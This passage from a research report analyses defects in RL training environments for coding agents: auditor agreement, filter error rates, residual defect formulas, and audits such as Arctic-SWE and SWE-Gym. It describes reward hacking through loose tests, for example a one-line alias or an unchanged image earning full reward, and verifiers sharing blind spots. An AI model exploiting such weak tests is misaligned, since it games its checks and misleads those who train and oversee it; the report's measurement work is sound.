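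Even if both models are right that a task is defective, low agreement on labels can lead to the wrong repair. A builder who repairs a task according to its label may strengthen the tests and leave a leaked answer in place. Low agreement also makes a published rate for one kind of fault, such as the 10.9% of Tmax tasks labelled as leaks, less reliable than the total defect rate.

#### Applying the check to the whole collection

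The 120 environments aren't a random sample of Tmax, so the 17 that Claude Opus 4.8 called clean can't simply be divided by 120. Weighting each row of the table by its share of the collection gives

0.358 × 6/15 + 0.642 × 11/105 ≈ 0.21.

By this estimate, Claude Opus 4.8 would call about 21% of Tmax clean, compared with 35.8% for GPT-5.4 and 7.7% for GPT 5.6 Sol.

The 21% estimate is very rough, partly because the clean row has only 15 environments. With 6 of 15 confirmed, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%. That uncertainty alone means the estimate could range from 14% to 30%.

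Another problem is that the sample drew equally from each verdict. Weak verifiers account for 63% of the Tmax tasks that GPT-5.4 called defective, but only one in seven of the defective environments in the sample. The calculation treats the 11 environments that Claude Opus 4.8 cleared as typical of all the defective tasks. If GPT-5.4 had labelled none of them as weak verifiers, the estimate would be about 17%. If it had labelled all 11 that way, the estimate would be 44%, and Claude Opus 4.8 would be the more lenient judge. This is unlikely, because Claude Opus 4.8 would have to have cleared 11 of the 15 weak verifiers and none of the other environments that GPT-5.4 faulted. Still, a sample of 60 clean and 60 weak-verifier tasks would have cost the same and given a much better estimate for the collection.

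### Accuracy on defects labelled by hand

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so checking their accuracy requires someone to establish independently which defects exist. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, researchers checked 80 unrepaired synthetic websites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects, an average of 16 each. In one shop, for example, an agent has to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page, the add-to-cart button doesn't change the cart, and the site has no way to mark an order as placed.

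Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the method reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Defects found | Defects missed | False reports | False repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 96.1% | 39.4% | 507 | 779 | 21 | 1.2% |
| One GPT-4 reading | 78.4% | 66.7% | 858 | 428 | 236 | 8.9% |
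| Majority vote of five GPT-4 readings | 83.1% | 73.6% | 946 | 340 | 192 | 6.1% |
| Full verification | 91.5% | 87.2% | 1,121 | 165 | 104 | 2.7% |

The last column is the share of repairs made for defects that didn't exist. It is lower than the share of false reports because not every report leads to a repair.

Full verification combines fixed rules with four GPT-4 verifiers, which separately check page structure, content, consistency between pages and whether each task can be completed. When one verifier finds a defect, the system has the relevant others recheck anything the defect might affect. Recall is highest for defects that the rules can catch (93.1%) and for those that make a task impossible (91.6%), and lowest for implausible or invalid content (84.2%).

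As the table shows, a defect total can be roughly right even when many of the individual labels are wrong. The number of reported defects equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. For a single GPT-4 reading, that gives 1,094 reports, only 15% below the true 1,286. But GPT-4 missed a third of the real defects, and more than a fifth of its reports were false. Its labels may be adequate for a rough defect count, but they are too unreliable for deciding what to repair.

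These figures don't transfer directly to Tmax. GPT-4 is much older than the models in the Tmax audits, and broken websites have different faults from weak tests. The figures also count individual defects rather than defective environments. With 16 defects per environment, even the fixed rules would almost always find at least one, so every method would flag nearly every environment as defective. The methods differ mainly in which defects they find. The people who labelled the defects also designed the full method, so their definition of a defect may favor it.

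#### Checks that run the environment

Auditors seem to agree more closely when they run an environment to answer a narrow question. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* counts a task as completable if a search finds a sequence of actions that completes it. Before repairs, the search succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. A separately written search program succeeded on 46.1%, and people replaying a sample of tasks put the figure at 44.8%. After full verification and repair, the three figures were 94.8%, 92.9% and 91.7%.

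The spread is about four points before repair and three after, far less than the 28 points between the Tmax audits. Results still conflicted on some individual tasks. Before repairs, 12.4% of tasks were feasible according to the original search but infeasible according to both other checks, and this fell to 2.3% afterwards. Feasibility is also easier to judge than the question in the Tmax audits, because one working sequence proves that a task is feasible, while no single attempt can prove that tests reject all wrong work.

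#### Judging attempts instead of environments

Some builders have compared automatic and human verdicts on a related question, whether an agent completed a task. *OpenComputer* (2026), which generates tasks in desktop software, had people assess 120 completed attempts. An LLM judge matched their verdict on 95 (79%), and a programmed verifier that inspects the software's final state matched it on 113 (94%). The LLM judge agreed with people more often on individual checklist items (92.2%), but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

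Verifiers written by a model can be less accurate. In *SCALECUA* (2026), another pipeline for desktop tasks, expert reviewers agreed with the generated verifiers on 82.5% of 160 examples.

A model judge can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* examined 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses one model judge for all its tasks, and found that the verdict changed on identical input for 72 of them. On 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct paraphrase. Random changes in verdict partly cancel out in a total, but they make a single verdict a poor basis for discarding a particular task. Auditing an environment is probably harder than judging an attempt, because an auditor has to imagine what future agents might do, while a judge assesses what one agent did.

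### When the writer, solver and judge share a mistake

Builders often defend their quality control by listing several checks. Several checks are much better than one if they make different mistakes, but checks that use models from the same family may make the same mistakes because those models have similar training.

In the log-counting task, bob's correct count is 5 because one line of the log stands for four repeated failures. Suppose the model that writes the environment overlooks this, so its reference solution counts 2 and its tests expect 2. The fail-to-pass check succeeds because the solution and the tests share the mistake. A solver from the same model family also counts 2 and earns the reward. A judge from that family calls the environment clean because its tests compare exact counts. During training, an agent that counts correctly gets a reward of 0.

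Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of faults come from misunderstandings that all three checks share, so that all three always miss them. Each check also misses 30% of the remaining faults, independently of the others. Each check on its own then misses 37% of all faults. If the checks were fully independent, all three would miss 0.37³ ≈ 5%. In fact they miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30³ ≈ 12%.

Adding more checks of the same kind would bring this closer to 10% but never below it.

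*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the errors that the worker makes. It writes this rate as Pr(V | W) and warns that good overall accuracy can hide a high value. If a generator makes its characteristic mistake in 10 of 100 environments, a judge that accepts all 10 and is right about the other 90 is 90% accurate but never catches that mistake. The paper adds that a judge from another model helps only if it makes different errors, and that builders should test this instead of assuming it.

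GPT-4 finds 66.7% of defects in a single reading and 73.6% by majority vote over five readings. If the readings were independent and every defect were equally hard to find, the vote would find 79%. The vote gained about seven percentage points instead of twelve, evidently because some defects are hard for GPT-4 to find every time.

Splitting verification into different checks helped more than repeating the same reading five times. Full verification reached 87.2% recall with 116,000 tokens per environment, while the five readings used 207,000. The language-model checks in full verification also used GPT-4, so builders can apparently reduce shared errors somewhat by asking one model different questions and adding mechanical checks.

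Evidence from outside this field suggests that agreement also depends on model family. *SynthAVE* (2026) had several models judge product data for online shops and found that agreement between judges clustered by model family, with similar patterns across languages. It notes that judges that pass its qualification test, which measures competence, can still fail in correlated ways. Models from the same family can still produce different totals. GPT-5.4 and GPT 5.6 Sol, which come from the same developer, differ by 28 points on Tmax. They may overlook many of the same faults while applying different standards to the faults they notice.

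Pipelines differ in how far they separate the model that writes tasks from the model that judges them. Ivison and colleagues used different models to write and judge the main Tmax collection, but for a smaller set of about 3,100 tasks they had Qwen 3.5 9B do all the generating, classifying and repairing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably wrote many of the *T1* tasks that it later audited. It rejected 39% of them, so a model can find faults in its own work. It is unknown how many of the tasks it accepted contain mistakes it can't detect.

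Wang and colleagues, who generate tasks on simulated personal computers, take more precautions than most. They use varied solvers and require three judges to agree. They also test the judgments by deliberately giving false feedback about the outcome, because language models tend to go along with what they are told. However, GLM-5.2, which writes the tasks and verifiers, is also one of the three solver models, and requiring unanimous agreement would not reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

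*Veritas* removes some of this dependence on opinion by running suspected shortcuts. In one part of its audit of benchmark verifiers, 27 of 82 tasks had at least one defect confirmed by a counterexample. A person or model still has to judge whether the work in the counterexample was correct. Such counts are best read as minimums, because a shortcut that no auditor thinks of never gets tested.

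## What a rejection rate implies about the defects that remain

A collection can still contain many defects after its builder discards half of all candidates. At that rejection rate, the finished collection could be 2% or 72% defective, depending on how faulty the candidates were and how well the filter recognized the faults. Few builders publish the figures needed to distinguish these cases.

### From "we rejected half" to "the rest are sound"

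The inference depends on four premises:

- The filter checks for every kind of fault that matters.
- It rejects nearly all the environments that have such a fault.
- It rejects few sound environments.
- The pipeline discards what the filter rejects and doesn't repair it.

Most filters check for only some faults. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software-repair tasks selected by a fail-to-pass check. They concluded that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%, had tests that reject some correct fixes. In about half of these, the tests require behavior that the bug report doesn't specify. The fail-to-pass check can't detect this fault, however many candidates it rejects for other reasons.

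Filters also make mistakes about the faults they do check for. With d as the defect rate among the candidates, and s and f as the shares of defective and sound environments that the filter rejects (its sensitivity and false rejection rate), the formula used for the Tmax judges gives a rejection rate of

r = ds + (1 − d)f,

and the residual defect rate is

d(1 − s) / (1 − r).

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are defective but that the pipeline keeps, and the denominator is the share of all candidates that it keeps. The table applies both formulas to two invented pipelines with 1,000 candidates each.

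| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate among candidates (d) | 50% | 80% |
| Filter sensitivity (s) | 98% | 55% |
| False rejection rate (f) | 2% | 30% |
| Defective environments rejected | 490 | 440 |
| Sound environments rejected | 10 | 60 |
| Defective environments kept | 10 | 360 |
| Sound environments kept | 490 | 140 |
| Rejection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Residual defect rate | 2% | 72% |

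Inspecting the rejected environments would not help the builder of pipeline B much. Of those 500, 440 (88%) are defective, so the filter would seem to work well. The problem is in the 500 accepted environments, which the builder may never inspect. Rejecting candidates at random could also produce a 50% rejection rate, and it would leave the defect rate unchanged.

If the filter stays the same, a higher rejection rate means that more of the candidates were defective, and so more defects get through. The results below assume a sensitivity of 90% and a false rejection rate of 10%.

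| Defect rate among candidates | Rejection rate | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 31% |

A stricter filter can also raise the rejection rate, and in that case the residual rate may fall. The rejection rate alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* gives real figures for a filter that the builders could have used. If they had discarded every task that their search program could not complete before repairs, they would have rejected 51.4% of tasks. In 12.4% of cases, though, both of the other checks found that a task marked feasible was not. If this is a share of the tasks marked feasible, about 12% of the remaining tasks would have been unsolvable. If it is a share of all tasks, the figure would have been about 26%. The rate for all faults would have been higher, since solvable tasks can also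 have faults.

The formulas also assume that the pipeline discards whatever it rejects. In Tmax, repaired tasks make up 91.7% of the finished collection. If one repair in ten failed, about 9% of the collection would be defective even if every other task were sound.

### Several filters in a row

Most pipelines use more than one filter. The effect of each is easiest to follow in odds, the number of defective environments divided by the number of sound ones. A filter keeps a share 1 − s of the defective environments and 1 − f of the sound ones, so it multiplies the odds of a defect by

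(1 − s) / (1 − f).

This factor is 0.02 for pipeline A and 0.64 for pipeline B. If filters err independently, their factors multiply. Three independent filters like pipeline B's would lower the odds that an environment is defective from 4 to about 1.06. They would discard 86% of candidates, and 52% of the remaining environments would still be defective. The factor can also exceed 1, as it does when solver attempts favor weak verifiers.

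Filters that miss the same defects do much worse together than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose half of the candidates are defective, and each filter, when used on unfiltered candidates, catches 70% of the defective ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. In one case, the filters err independently. In the other, no filter can detect the faults in 20% of the defective environments, and each filter catches 87.5% of the rest, so a single filter still catches 70% overall.

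| Filter | Share rejected at this stage, independent errors | Residual defect rate | Share rejected at this stage, shared blind spot | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Second | 25% | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Third | 16% | 4% | 9% | 22% |

With a shared blind spot, the third filter makes the collection slightly worse, because it finds almost no further defects but still discards 10% of the sound environments. Its low rejection rate could easily be mistaken for evidence that few defects remained. Each of the three filters would catch 70% of the defective environments among fresh candidates, but the second catches only 29% of those that reach it, and the third only 5%. A builder who tests each filter separately and multiplies the results would therefore expect 4% of the remaining environments to be defective, when the actual share is 22%.

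#### How the order of stages affects the counts

An environment with two faults counts only towards the stage that rejects it first. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates don't build, 400 have weak tests, 150 have both faults, and both filters are perfect. If the build check comes first, it rejects 20% of the candidates, and a judge then rejects 250 of the remaining 800 (31%) for weak tests. If the judge comes first, it rejects 40%, and the build check rejects only 50 of the remaining 600 (8%). Both orders discard the same 450 environments, but the second makes the builder's containers look much more reliable.

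Builders usually run the build check early because it takes little compute and later stages need a working container. Published counts are therefore more likely to understate the number of weak tests and leaks than the number of failed builds.

The same problem arises when a classification allows only one cause. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, several defects can block the same task, but the researchers blame only the first that applies in this order: a missing workflow step, a broken link, contradictory data, implausible content. The paper reports that feasibility defects such as missing steps are the most likely to block a task, but this order partly favors that result. A separate experiment avoids the problem by putting individual types of defect back into repaired websites.

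### How to estimate a filter's error rates

#### Planting known defects

A builder can take environments known to be sound, break each one in a known way and count how many the filter rejects. In the log-counting task, the builder could delete the test of bob's count or leave a finished failed.csv in the container. The share rejected is an estimate of s, and running the filter on the unbroken originals gives an estimate of f.

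*Veritas* includes a small control of this kind, in which its auditing agent examined one verifier written to be correct and another with a planted defect. Such a test can expose an auditor that doesn't work at all, but it is too small to measure error rates. Even a filter that caught all of 20 planted defects could plausibly miss up to 14% of similar ones, because a filter that catches 86% of such defects would catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

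Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate computers, lists 11 defects from its own development, along with the automatic check that now rejects each one. Some appeared only when real models ran, because no scripted test produced the behavior that revealed them. A builder who planted only defects that a script can trigger would leave out this kind and probably overestimate s. The 11 defects can't be used to estimate s, because the current checks were designed to catch them.

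A planted defect can also have unintended effects. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers altered valid records of an agent's work so that they broke a stated rule. One kind of alteration also broke a second rule, and the original answer key counted auditors' reports of the second violation as false alarms. The researchers corrected the key and rescored the stored answers. Without the correction, the auditors' false alarm rate would have been too high.

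#### Auditing both kept and rejected environments

Builders can avoid artificial defects by auditing random samples of the environments that a filter kept and of those it rejected. If a share x of the kept environments and a share y of the rejected ones turn out to be defective, then

d = ry + (1 − r)x, s = ry / d, and f = r(1 − y) / (1 − d).

The residual defect rate is x, so a builder who needs only that figure doesn't have to audit the rejected environments. Auditing them as well shows how many sound environments the filter rejected and whether it detects defects much better than chance.

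GPT-5.4 rejected 64.2% of items (r). In the blind check by Yao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 9 of 15 accepted items (x) and 94 of 105 rejected items (y) to be defective. If Claude Opus 4.8 was always right and the samples were representative, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of about 73% and a false rejection rate of about 32%, and 60% of the items it accepted would still be defective.

These estimates are weak because the sample has only 15 kept tasks. They also describe the collection before Yao and colleagues removed the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed to solve.

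#### Comparing two auditors

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two auditors' findings to estimate how many defects both missed. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that in software inspections, many more defects probably remain if most of those found were reported by only one inspector, and few if the inspectors mostly found the same ones.

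The method needs three counts, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out: the defects that only the first auditor found (a), those that only the second found (b) and those that both found (m). The second auditor found m of the a + m defects that the first one found. If the second auditor is equally good at finding the defects that the first one missed, the number that neither found is about

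ab / m.

Suppose one auditor finds 30 defective environments that the other misses, the other finds 20 that the first misses, and both find another 30. The estimated number that both missed is 30 × 20 / 30 = 20, which brings the estimated total to 100.

The SWE-Gym audit shows how this can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge every test condition that the original code failed. When either model suspected a condition was unfair, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the bug report and ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix. Of the 1,091 verdicts that a task was faulty, both models upheld 963 and only one model upheld the other 128. The formula gives at most 64 × 64 / 963 ≈ 4 missed tasks, no matter how the 128 are divided between the models.

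A direct check suggests a higher number. Zhang and colleagues found 2 faulty tasks in a random sample of 79 that the audit had cleared. At that rate, about 23 of the 910 cleared tasks would be faulty, although with only two cases found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 80.

The formula's estimate is probably too low because the two audits were not independent. On 374 tasks, the models reviewed each other's alternative fixes and debated the verdict, which increased their agreement. Some faults are also harder to find than others, so both models tend to miss the same ones. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for differences in bug visibility and inspector skill. These versions can reduce the error from shared misses, and builders can avoid the error from discussion by recording both verdicts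 before the models confer.

False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If each auditor wrongly flags different sound environments, their flags overlap less and the formula predicts defects that don't exist. Two human annotators checked 45 of the test conditions flagged in SWE-Gym and agreed that passing 33 of them required information missing from both the bug report and the code. Among 30 conditions that neither model had flagged, one annotator found 3 such cases and the other found 1. The audit was much better than chance, but some of its flags may have been wrong.

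### Correcting an observed defect rate

When a builder knows a judge's error rates, the formula for r can also be solved for d. If the judge flags a share p of a collection, the corrected defect rate is

d = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language models and notes that it requires s > f, meaning the judge is better than chance.

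*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic error rates, although for a different task. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether points made by two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others, so s was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. Suppose a judge with these error rates flags 300 of 1,000 environments in a finished collection. The corrected defect rate is

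(0.300 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) ≈ 32%.

The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this rate. Given the number of environments audited and the size of the two calibration samples, the true rate is probably between 27% and 37%. The range would be wider if many of the environments came from the same repository or starting task, since such environments tend to share faults. The study of AI reviewers had a similar problem with comments on the same paper, so it resampled whole papers to calculate its error margins.

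*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unreliable when s and f are close together. In pipeline B, the gap is 25 percentage points, and a flag rate of 50% gives a corrected defect rate of 80%. That rate would fall to 67% if the true sensitivity were 60% instead of 55%, and rise to 100% if it were 50%. For pipeline A, a five-point error in sensitivity would change the corrected rate by less than three points.

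When few environments are defective, the judge's false alarm rate matters most. If the judge in the example flagged only 3% of environments, which is less than its false alarm rate, the formula would give a negative defect rate, which analysts normally replace with zero. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested the correction in simulated antibody surveys. Largely because of this replacement, the correction overestimated the true rate when at most 5% of people had antibodies and the test wrongly flagged at least 5% of those without them.

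A collection can contain defects even if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the automatic judge reported no failures, although its recall on known failure patterns was only about 20%. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of catching each defective item, zero flags in 100 items would still be compatible with a defect rate of up to about 15%. Zero flags would put no limit on the rate of defects that the judge could never recognize.

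The error rates must also apply to the same unit and the same kind of pool as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* measures recall by failure pattern but the flag rate by conversation turn, so it treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. A method that finds 87.2% of individual defects, as in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, would find all 16 defects on a typical unrepaired site only about 11% of the time (0.872¹⁶) if its misses were independent. Error rates measured on fresh candidates can also be too low for a finished collection, because earlier filters have already removed the defects that are easiest to find.

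### What builders would have to publish

A reader could calculate or check the residual defect rate if the builder published the following figures:

- the number of candidates entering and leaving each stage, with discarded and repaired environments counted separately
- the kinds of fault that count as a defect, and whether the count is of defects, tasks or whole environments
- the defect rate in a random sample of the finished collection, with the sample size and the method of checking
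- the defect rate in a random sample of the discards
- the error rates of whoever did the checking, measured on planted or independently confirmed defects
- the results of running every filter on the same sample of candidates, which would show how far the filters overlap

An audit of the finished collection is the most useful of these, because it measures the residual rate directly. A random sample of 200 environments would be enough to estimate a residual rate of 10% to within about four percentage points, if the auditors made few mistakes.

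Three pipelines, two of them introduced earlier, show how much of this information builders provide. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes the third, an Amazon pipeline that plans each task's solution and scoring criteria before it builds the environment.

| Figure | Zhou and colleagues | Noronha and colleagues | *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and environments kept | 1,200 and 912, with counts for each stage | 350 and 297, 350 and 280, 100 and 92 | 500 and 500, after repair |
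| Audit of the finished collection | None for defects | People checked every kept productivity task, but there is no count of faults | 8.3% of 240 replayed tasks not executable |
| Audit of the discards | None | None | Not applicable |
| Error rates of the filters | None | None | Precision and recall for individual defects |
| Overlap between filters | None | None | Results with each verifier removed |

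For the machine-learning tasks of Zhou and colleagues, a reader can calculate the rejection rate but not the residual rate.

Noronha and colleagues had human inspectors check that each productivity task they kept had a reachable answer and suitable scoring criteria. If the inspectors removed every faulty task they found, the share of faulty tasks that remains depends on how many they overlooked. Noronha and colleagues do report a rejection count for another pipeline. They generated 300 tasks with the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, which builds environments on Python and SQLite, then reviewed the tasks by hand and kept 217, a rejection rate of 28%.

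The *AutoGym* results also suggest that more candidates were faulty than the rejection rate implies. In the harder of the two productivity sets, the builders discarded 70 of 350 candidates, or 20%. About 105 tasks were easy for Claude Opus 4.6 before the three rounds of repair and about 143 were easy afterwards, so at least 38 of the kept tasks became easy. Adding the discards gives at least 108 candidates, or 31%, that the pipeline either dropped or apparently changed substantially. Some of the 38 may have been sound tasks that the repairs made easier, and a few may have changed category by chance.

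*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* provides enough data to estimate a residual rate, at least for unsolvable tasks. The replay of 240 tasks gives a rate of 8.3%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 12%. The rate for whole websites is much less clear. The builders themselves counted an average of 3.3 defects per site after repair, of which 0.7 blocked a task, but they don't report how many sites had no defects.

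## Defects found in environments that had passed their filters

Several teams have audited finished collections to measure their remaining defect rates. The largest audit, *Arctic-SWE*, re-checked 21,099 software-repair tasks from three published collections. Of the tasks that again passed the standard fail-to-pass check, an auditing agent accepted only 35% without changes.

Most of these audits cover mined tasks, which builders take from the history of real software projects. Typically, people wrote the bug report, fix and tests for their own purposes, and the pipeline packages them as an environment. In a wholly generated task, a model wrote all three. Mined and generated tasks can have different kinds of defects, so a defect rate for one is only weak evidence about the other.

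### Running the reference fixes again

The builders of R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE all applied a fail-to-pass check before release. *Arctic-SWE* repeated the check on all three collections without using a language model.

| | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3,606 | 6,584 | 10,909 | 21,099 |
| No container image | 0 | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| Team could not measure the result | 69 | 317 | 197 | 583 |
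| Failed validation | 22 | 959 | 1,364 | 2,345 |
| Total rejected | 91 (2.5%) | 1,276 (19.4%) | 1,871 (17.2%) | 3,238 (15.3%) |

The 15.3% somewhat overstates the share of broken tasks. The 583 tasks with no reliable result include sandbox errors and tests that never started, which the team's own setup may have caused. Another 176 tasks failed validation because their tests use a format that the team's recording tool couldn't read. Excluding both groups leaves 2,479 tasks, or 11.7%. In most of these (1,652), the reference fix doesn't make the required tests pass.

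A task can also pass this check once and fail it later. When the team returned to 5,351 of the accepted tasks to improve their tests, 136 (2.5%) no longer passed, and 127 of these came from Scale-SWE. About one in five of a sample of these failures passed when retried with fewer containers running at once, so an overloaded machine caused some of the failures.

### Scoring wrong fixes

An auditing agent running on Qwen3.8-27B then reviewed the 17,861 tasks that passed. The agent has access to the reference fix and the tests and can run commands in the container. It first checks whether the reference fix solves the reported problem. If so, it checks whether the tests verify what the bug report requests, and finally whether the report mentions everything the tests require.

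To judge the tests, the agent writes new fixes and scores them with the program that computes the reward in training. Some are plausible but wrong, such as a shortcut that handles only the reported case, and the agent writes these from the bug report alone. Others are correct but work differently from the reference fix. The agent labels the tests too loose if a wrong fix gets full reward and too strict if a correct one gets none.

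One SWE-rebench task was to rename the class EnumMeta to EnumType. The agent instead added a single line that makes EnumType an alias for EnumMeta, and all 20 tests passed. In an R2E-Gym task, the agent had to make a function invert black-and-white images. The only test that counts towards the reward calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a version that returns the image unchanged earned full reward.

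Tests that are too strict can be just as misleading. In another task, a program's help text leaves out one of its options. The agent added the option to the printed text, as requested in the bug report, but received no reward because the test passes only if the function returns the text instead of printing it. That requirement isn't in the bug report.

| Verdict | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | Total |
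|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too loose | 986 (28.1%) | 1,155 (21.8%) | 3,210 (35.5%) | 5,351 (30.0%) |
| Tests too strict | 282 (8.0%) | 1,227 (23.1%) | 1,634 (18.1%) | 3,143 (17.6%) |
| Tests check something else | 28 (0.8%) | 642 (12.1%) | 215 (2.4%) | 885 (5.0%) |
| Reference fix inadequate | 96 (2.7%) | 499 (9.4%) | 331 (3.7%) | 926 (5.2%) |
| Accepted with a rewritten report | 330 (9.4%) | 473 (8.9%) | 430 (4.8%) | 1,233 (6.9%) |
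| Accepted unchanged | 1,756 (50.0%) | 1,303 (24.5%) | 3,208 (35.5%) | 6,267 (35.1%) |
| No usable verdict | 37 (1.1%) | 9 (0.2%) | 10 (0.1%) | 56 (0.3%) |
| Tasks judged | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |

The tests conflict with the bug report in 9,379 tasks, or 52.5%. The agent accepted 7,500 tasks, but it first had to add a missing requirement to the report in 1,233 of them. If those 1,233 also count as defective as released, about 65% of the tasks that passed the fail-to-pass check are defective. The rate is 49% for R2E-Gym, 64% for Scale-SWE and 75% for SWE-rebench V2.

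The collections rank in the same order by first-pass rejection rate. With only three collections, this could be chance, but it fits the earlier point that a high rejection rate can be a sign of more defects among the remaining tasks.

Another 307 tasks have both loose tests and an inadequate reference fix. Each task gets only one verdict, so these appear only in the row for inadequate fixes. Including them raises the share with loose tests from 30.0% to 31.7%.

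### The auditing agent's own errors

The scores come from running code, but the agent decides whether a fix is wrong or correct. If it misunderstands the bug report, it may judge a correct fix to be wrong and label sound tests too loose for accepting it. The published examples are the agent's own accounts of what it ran, and nobody re-ran them independently.

Before trying to repair the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, the team had a second agent recheck whether the tests were really loose. It concluded that 281 tasks (5.3%) did not have loose tests. The share was 11.9% for R2E-Gym and about 4% for the other two collections. If the first audit was wrong about all 281, the rate of loose tests would fall from 30.0% to 28.4%. The true number of errors could be higher, because both agents use the same model.

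The repair agent produced tests labeled stricter for 4,909 of the tasks. For most of these, the final check confirmed only that the new tests reject the faulty code and accept the reference fix. The team later added a check that the new tests reject a specific wrong fix, but ran it on only 20 tasks. The best evidence that the new tests are stricter is indirect, and comes from models that did better on other tasks after training with them.

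This second check didn't cover the 3,143 tasks with tests labeled too strict, so the reported rate of overly strict tests is less certain. The reported rate of loose tests could be too low, because the agent may have missed some wrong fixes that would pass the tests.

A loose test doesn't necessarily lead to many wrong rewards. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined successful attempts that other researchers had used to train a coding model on R2E-Gym. Rajan took one attempt per task from five projects, set aside those identical to the official fix, and ran the others to compare their behavior with it. Of 485 attempts, 81 gave a different result from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. A model judged 26 of these to be wrong fixes, or 5.4% of the attempts (95% interval about 4% to 8%).

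*Arctic-SWE* found loose tests in 28% of R2E-Gym tasks, about five times that rate. The two figures are compatible because a task's tests can accept a wrong fix that a particular agent never writes.

### A closer look at SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym and found tests that reject some correct fixes in 55% of tasks. The rate for this kind of fault is much lower in *Arctic-SWE*, where tests labeled too strict and reports with a missing requirement together make up 24.5% of tasks. They make up 32% in SWE-rebench V2, which has the highest rate of the three collections.

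Part of the difference may come from the tasks, but the methods also differ. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models assess every test condition separately. The *Arctic-SWE* agent gave each task one verdict, so a task with one test that was too loose and another that was too strict could be counted under only one of those defects. The 24.5% therefore probably underestimates how often tests demand something unstated.

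Several results support the SWE-Gym verdicts. In an earlier project, human annotators had marked 726 of the tasks because their tests or fixes went beyond the bug report. Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 82% of those tasks, compared with 37% of 1,149 others. They also tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the report. On the tasks they managed to repair, a small model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts than it had before. On one of them, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. Its average on unchanged tasks didn't change.

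In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 original tasks, 77 of which the small model failed to solve in eight attempts. Of these 77, 57 (74%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 83%) had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. In this collection, repeated failure is usually a sign of a defect, although about a quarter of the unsolved tasks had no such fault and may just have been too hard for the model.

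Removing these tasks doesn't remove the loosely tested ones. Zhang and colleagues also selected 512 tasks that had passed their audit, some after repair, and collected the small model's rewarded fixes. For 224 of these tasks (44%), at least one of those fixes broke something that had worked before. Two people each reviewed 15 of the fixes that the audit had called wrong, and agreed with the audit on 10 and 12 respectively. Even if a third of the audit's verdicts were mistaken, many of the tasks would still reward bad fixes. By contrast, few tasks in Zhang and colleagues' random sample of cleared tasks had tests that reject correct fixes.

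### Partly and wholly generated tasks

Scale-SWE's bug fixes come from real projects, but *Arctic-SWE* is inconsistent about where Scale-SWE's tests came from. It describes them in one passage as human-written tests from pull requests, and in another as tests written by an agent, after which a second agent wrote the bug report to match them. The second account is more likely to be right because it includes the rules those agents followed.

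If so, Scale-SWE shows what may happen when models write both the instruction and the tests. A report written from the tests should mention most of what they require, and *Arctic-SWE* rewrote reports less often for Scale-SWE than for the other two collections. But matching the report to the tests doesn't make the tests thorough, and Scale-SWE has the highest rate of loose tests, at 35.5% compared with 21.8% for SWE-rebench V2. SWE-rebench V2 tasks tend to have more tests, which could explain some of this gap.

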